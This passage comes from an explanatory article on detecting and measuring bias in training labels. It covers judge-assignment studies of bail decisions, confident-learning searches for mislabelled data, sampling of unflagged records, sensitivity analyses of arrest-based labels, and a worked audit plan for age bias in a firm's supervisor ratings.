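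Random assignment can reveal more when there is also an outcome that the evaluator doesn't decide. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the nearly random assignment of judges to cases in New York City. They wanted to compare release rates for Black and white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again if released. They couldn't do this directly because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

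They estimated each racial group's average risk from differences between judges. Suppose judges who release 60% of a group see misconduct from 15% of those they release, and judges who release 80% see misconduct from 20%. If the trend is a straight line, a judge who released everyone would see misconduct from 25%, which is the group's average risk.

Once researchers know what share of a group would commit misconduct if released, they can calculate how often judges release those defendants and how often they release the others. Suppose that share is 25%, judges release 70% of the group, and 17.5% of those released commit misconduct. Then 12.25% of the group are released and commit misconduct, so judges release 49% of the risky defendants (12.25 / 25) and 77% of the others (57.75 / 75). Researchers can then compare these rates between Black and white defendants.

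Arnold and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates was between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the rest reflected differences in risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), they applied the method to an algorithm that recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the gap in its recommendations. Their later paper, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), used the same source of evidence to adjust the inputs that differed by race among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The new algorithms were fairer and more accurate.

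The calculation is more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone than when the most lenient judge releases half, because researchers have to extrapolate less. It also treats recorded misconduct as actual misconduct, although new arrests depend partly on policing. The firm has a bigger problem because its only outcome measure is a supervisor's rating. Randomly assigning employees to supervisors would show which supervisors rate older employees more harshly than other supervisors do, but the firm would still need something like the test calls to find a markdown that all supervisors share.

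### Searching the labels for mistakes

Some software searches for wrong labels without outside evidence. In confident learning, a developer splits the records into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. The developer repeats this for every part, and the software flags labels that differ from the model's confident predictions. An auditor can then check whether one group's labels are flagged more often.

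Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested this on 30,000 photographs of faces. The label for each photograph was a mask, an outline separating the part to be recognised from the background. The researchers shrank the masks for some of the women and left the men's alone. They then ran the search twice, first against the altered masks, as an auditor would have to, and then against the originals:

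| Share of women's masks altered | Suspected error rate overall, against altered masks | Error rate for women, against original masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.13% | 2.33% |
| 25% | 5.10% | 2.72% |
| 50% | 7.56% | 6.96% |
| 75% | 6.15% | 15.44% |
| 100% | 3.06% | 18.44% |

The search worked well when only some of the women's masks had been altered. With 50% altered, it showed that the suspected errors were concentrated among women and that their masks were too small. When the researchers altered every woman's mask, the suspected error rate fell almost back to normal, because the model had learned to draw women's outlines too small and its predictions matched the altered labels. The check against the original masks found the most errors in this case.

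The same would happen with ratings. Suppose 100 older employees with nearly identical files are all good at the job. If supervisors wrongly label 20 of them "not good", those labels look out of place and the search can flag them. If supervisors mislabel 80, the 20 correct labels look out of place instead. If they mislabel all 100, no label looks out of place.

The comparison between groups can fail even sooner if both have faulty labels. In another test, Parikh and colleagues altered the masks for 85% of women and 65% of men. The suspected error rates were then almost equal (a ratio of 0.98), although the model's outlines were 8.9 percentage points less accurate for women than for men when measured against the original masks.

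Extra flags for one group don't prove bias. In a collection of skin photographs, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers changed anything. Some of that gap may come from images that are harder to outline. At the firm, older employees might get more flags because their careers are more varied and their ratings are harder to predict.

A small set of correct labels was much more useful. In a smaller version of the face experiment with half the women's masks altered, further training on some of the original masks cut the gap in the model's true accuracy from 10.7 points to 0.5. Measured against the altered masks, the gap barely changed (from 11.9 to 11.6), so an auditor without the originals would have thought the correction had failed.

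### Checking the records nobody flagged

Checking only the ratings that such a search flags isn't enough, as Farahat's study of job postings shows. When the language model labelled a posting as remote, it was right about 95% of the time, judging by the posting's text. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it caught, because it tended to miss a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was 0.086 log points (about 9%) instead of 0.14 (about 15%).

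Suppose a search flags 250 of the firm's 5,000 ratings. Auditors check 100 of the flagged ratings and find 90 wrong, then check 200 of the 4,750 unflagged ratings and find 20 wrong. At these rates, about 225 flagged ratings and 475 unflagged ratings are wrong, so the search missed about two-thirds of the errors. If most of the missed errors are in older employees' ratings, correcting only the flagged ratings could leave the bias almost intact.

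Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records drawn from both flagged and unflagged cases, followed by a second sample that uses Neyman's rule:

records to check in a category ∝ number of records in it × standard deviation of the errors in it

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.3 in both categories (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1), so 95% of the next batch should be unflagged ratings. If a pilot finds no errors among n records in a category, Farahat assumes the error rate could be as high as 3/n, so that the rule still samples that category.

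### How much label bias would overturn a finding

When no better measure is available, an auditor can calculate how biased the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The labels are arrests, so they miss anyone who reoffends without being caught.

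The same method works for the firm's employees. Suppose supervisors label 200 of 1,000 older employees "good", and the model selects 150 of those 200 and 60 of the other 800. Measured against the labels, the false negative rate is 50/200, or 25%. Now suppose 50 of the 800 employees labelled "not good" were actually good. If the model selected all 50, the true rate is 50/250, or 20%. If it rejected all of them, the rate is 100/250, or 40%. A finding that the model treats older and younger employees equally, with a false negative rate of 25% in both groups, could therefore be wrong in either direction.

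The true rate is probably higher than 25%. To keep it at or below 25%, the model would have to select at least 38 of the 50 mislabelled employees, doing as well with them as with the employees whose labels it learned from. Fogliato and colleagues think this is unlikely in their setting, and it seems even less likely for a model trained to imitate the supervisors who made the mistakes.

One study's main example was COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that appeared to be calibrated by race. The researchers assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants but missed some white reoffenders. Missing 20 white reoffenders, all at one score level, would have made the tool fail one calibration test. If no more than 10% of the reoffenders at any score could be missing, it would have taken 30. In a different test, the tool could fail if the missing reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, and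 would fail at 7% however they were distributed.

The analysis can also show how a tool that seems biased might not be. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it clearly failed the calibration test. But it would have been calibrated for actual reoffending if arrest records had missed 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended, in the right pattern across scores.

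Such results show only what is possible, and the range can be too wide to be useful. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. If missing reoffenders made up 12% of those defendants, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. Assumptions about who is missing would narrow the range, but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduced these bounds by computer, warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

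### An audit plan for the firm

Before collecting anything, the firm should write down what it means by good performance and the smallest markdown it cares about, say 0.2 points. It should also keep the employees it will audit out of the model's training data. The audit then has five steps:

1. **All 5,000 ratings.** The auditor compares the age gap across supervisors, form items and years. This can't clear the ratings, but it shows where to look and whether the firm has used different forms.
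2. **Test calls for 520 current employees, half of them older.** The firm picks them at random within each age group, whatever their ratings. The first 60 serve as a pilot to check that the scorers agree.
3. **Blind re-rating of ordinary calls for 300 of the same people.** Two readers score five transcripts for each person. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours.
4. **An age swap with 40 supervisors, if either of the last two tests finds a gap.** Each supervisor rates 20 transcripts from strangers with randomly assigned ages.
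5. **A sensitivity analysis of the results.**

The 520 comes from the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

people per group = 2 × 2.8² × variance of (rating − test score) / markdown²

If ratings have a variance of 1 and a reliability of .60, their random error has a variance of 0.40, and the test, with a reliability of .70, adds about 0.26 to that error variance. Detecting a markdown of 0.2 points then requires about 260 people per group. The estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 points, compared with 0.18 for the 300 people in the blind re-rating.

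The age swap is less precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point and supervisors' markdowns vary by 0.4, the swap would reliably detect an average markdown of about 0.27 points. It couldn't identify which supervisors were prejudiced, because the estimate for each supervisor would have a standard error of about 0.45.

These are the conclusions that the main results would permit:

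| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The age gap is the same for every supervisor | The ratings may be fair, or all supervisors may share a bias |
| Both test calls and blind re-rating indicate a markdown near 0.4 | The ratings undervalue older employees' handling of calls, and the firm shouldn't train on them uncorrected |
| Test calls indicate 0.4, but blind re-rating indicates 0 | Older employees do as well on identical calls but worse on ordinary ones, so the firm should look at shifts and call routing |
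| Both indicate a markdown near 0 | A large markdown for call handling is unlikely, unless both measures share the supervisors' bias |
| The ratings look fair, but older people beat their predictions on the test | The model underrates them for another reason, such as missing inputs |
| The age swap finds a markdown | Supervisors respond to age itself, at least when judging strangers |
| The age swap finds nothing | Supervisors may still be biased towards people they know |

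The sensitivity analysis shows how much bias in the test would overturn each conclusion. Suppose the test calls give a markdown of 0.38 points, with a margin of 0.14. The test would have to favour older employees by at least 0.24 points to account for the markdown. If the estimate is instead 0.02, with the same margin, the markdown could be as high as 0.16. A markdown of 0.2, the smallest that the firm cares about, could then go undetected if the test were only 0.04 points too hard on older employees. Even with 520 people, a smaller bias in the test would overturn a finding of no markdown than a finding of one.

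Coaching needs separate evidence because it doesn't appear in calls or transcripts. The firm could ask new starters who helped them, without telling them what the answers are for.

The tests so far cover only people the firm hired and who stayed, but the model will rank applicants. Before using the model, the firm could invite 400 randomly chosen applicants, half of them older, to take the test calls before any hiring decision. It could then check whether older and younger applicants with the same prediction do equally well, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points. The applicants would not have to work under a supervisor first, so the check would include people the model would have rejected.
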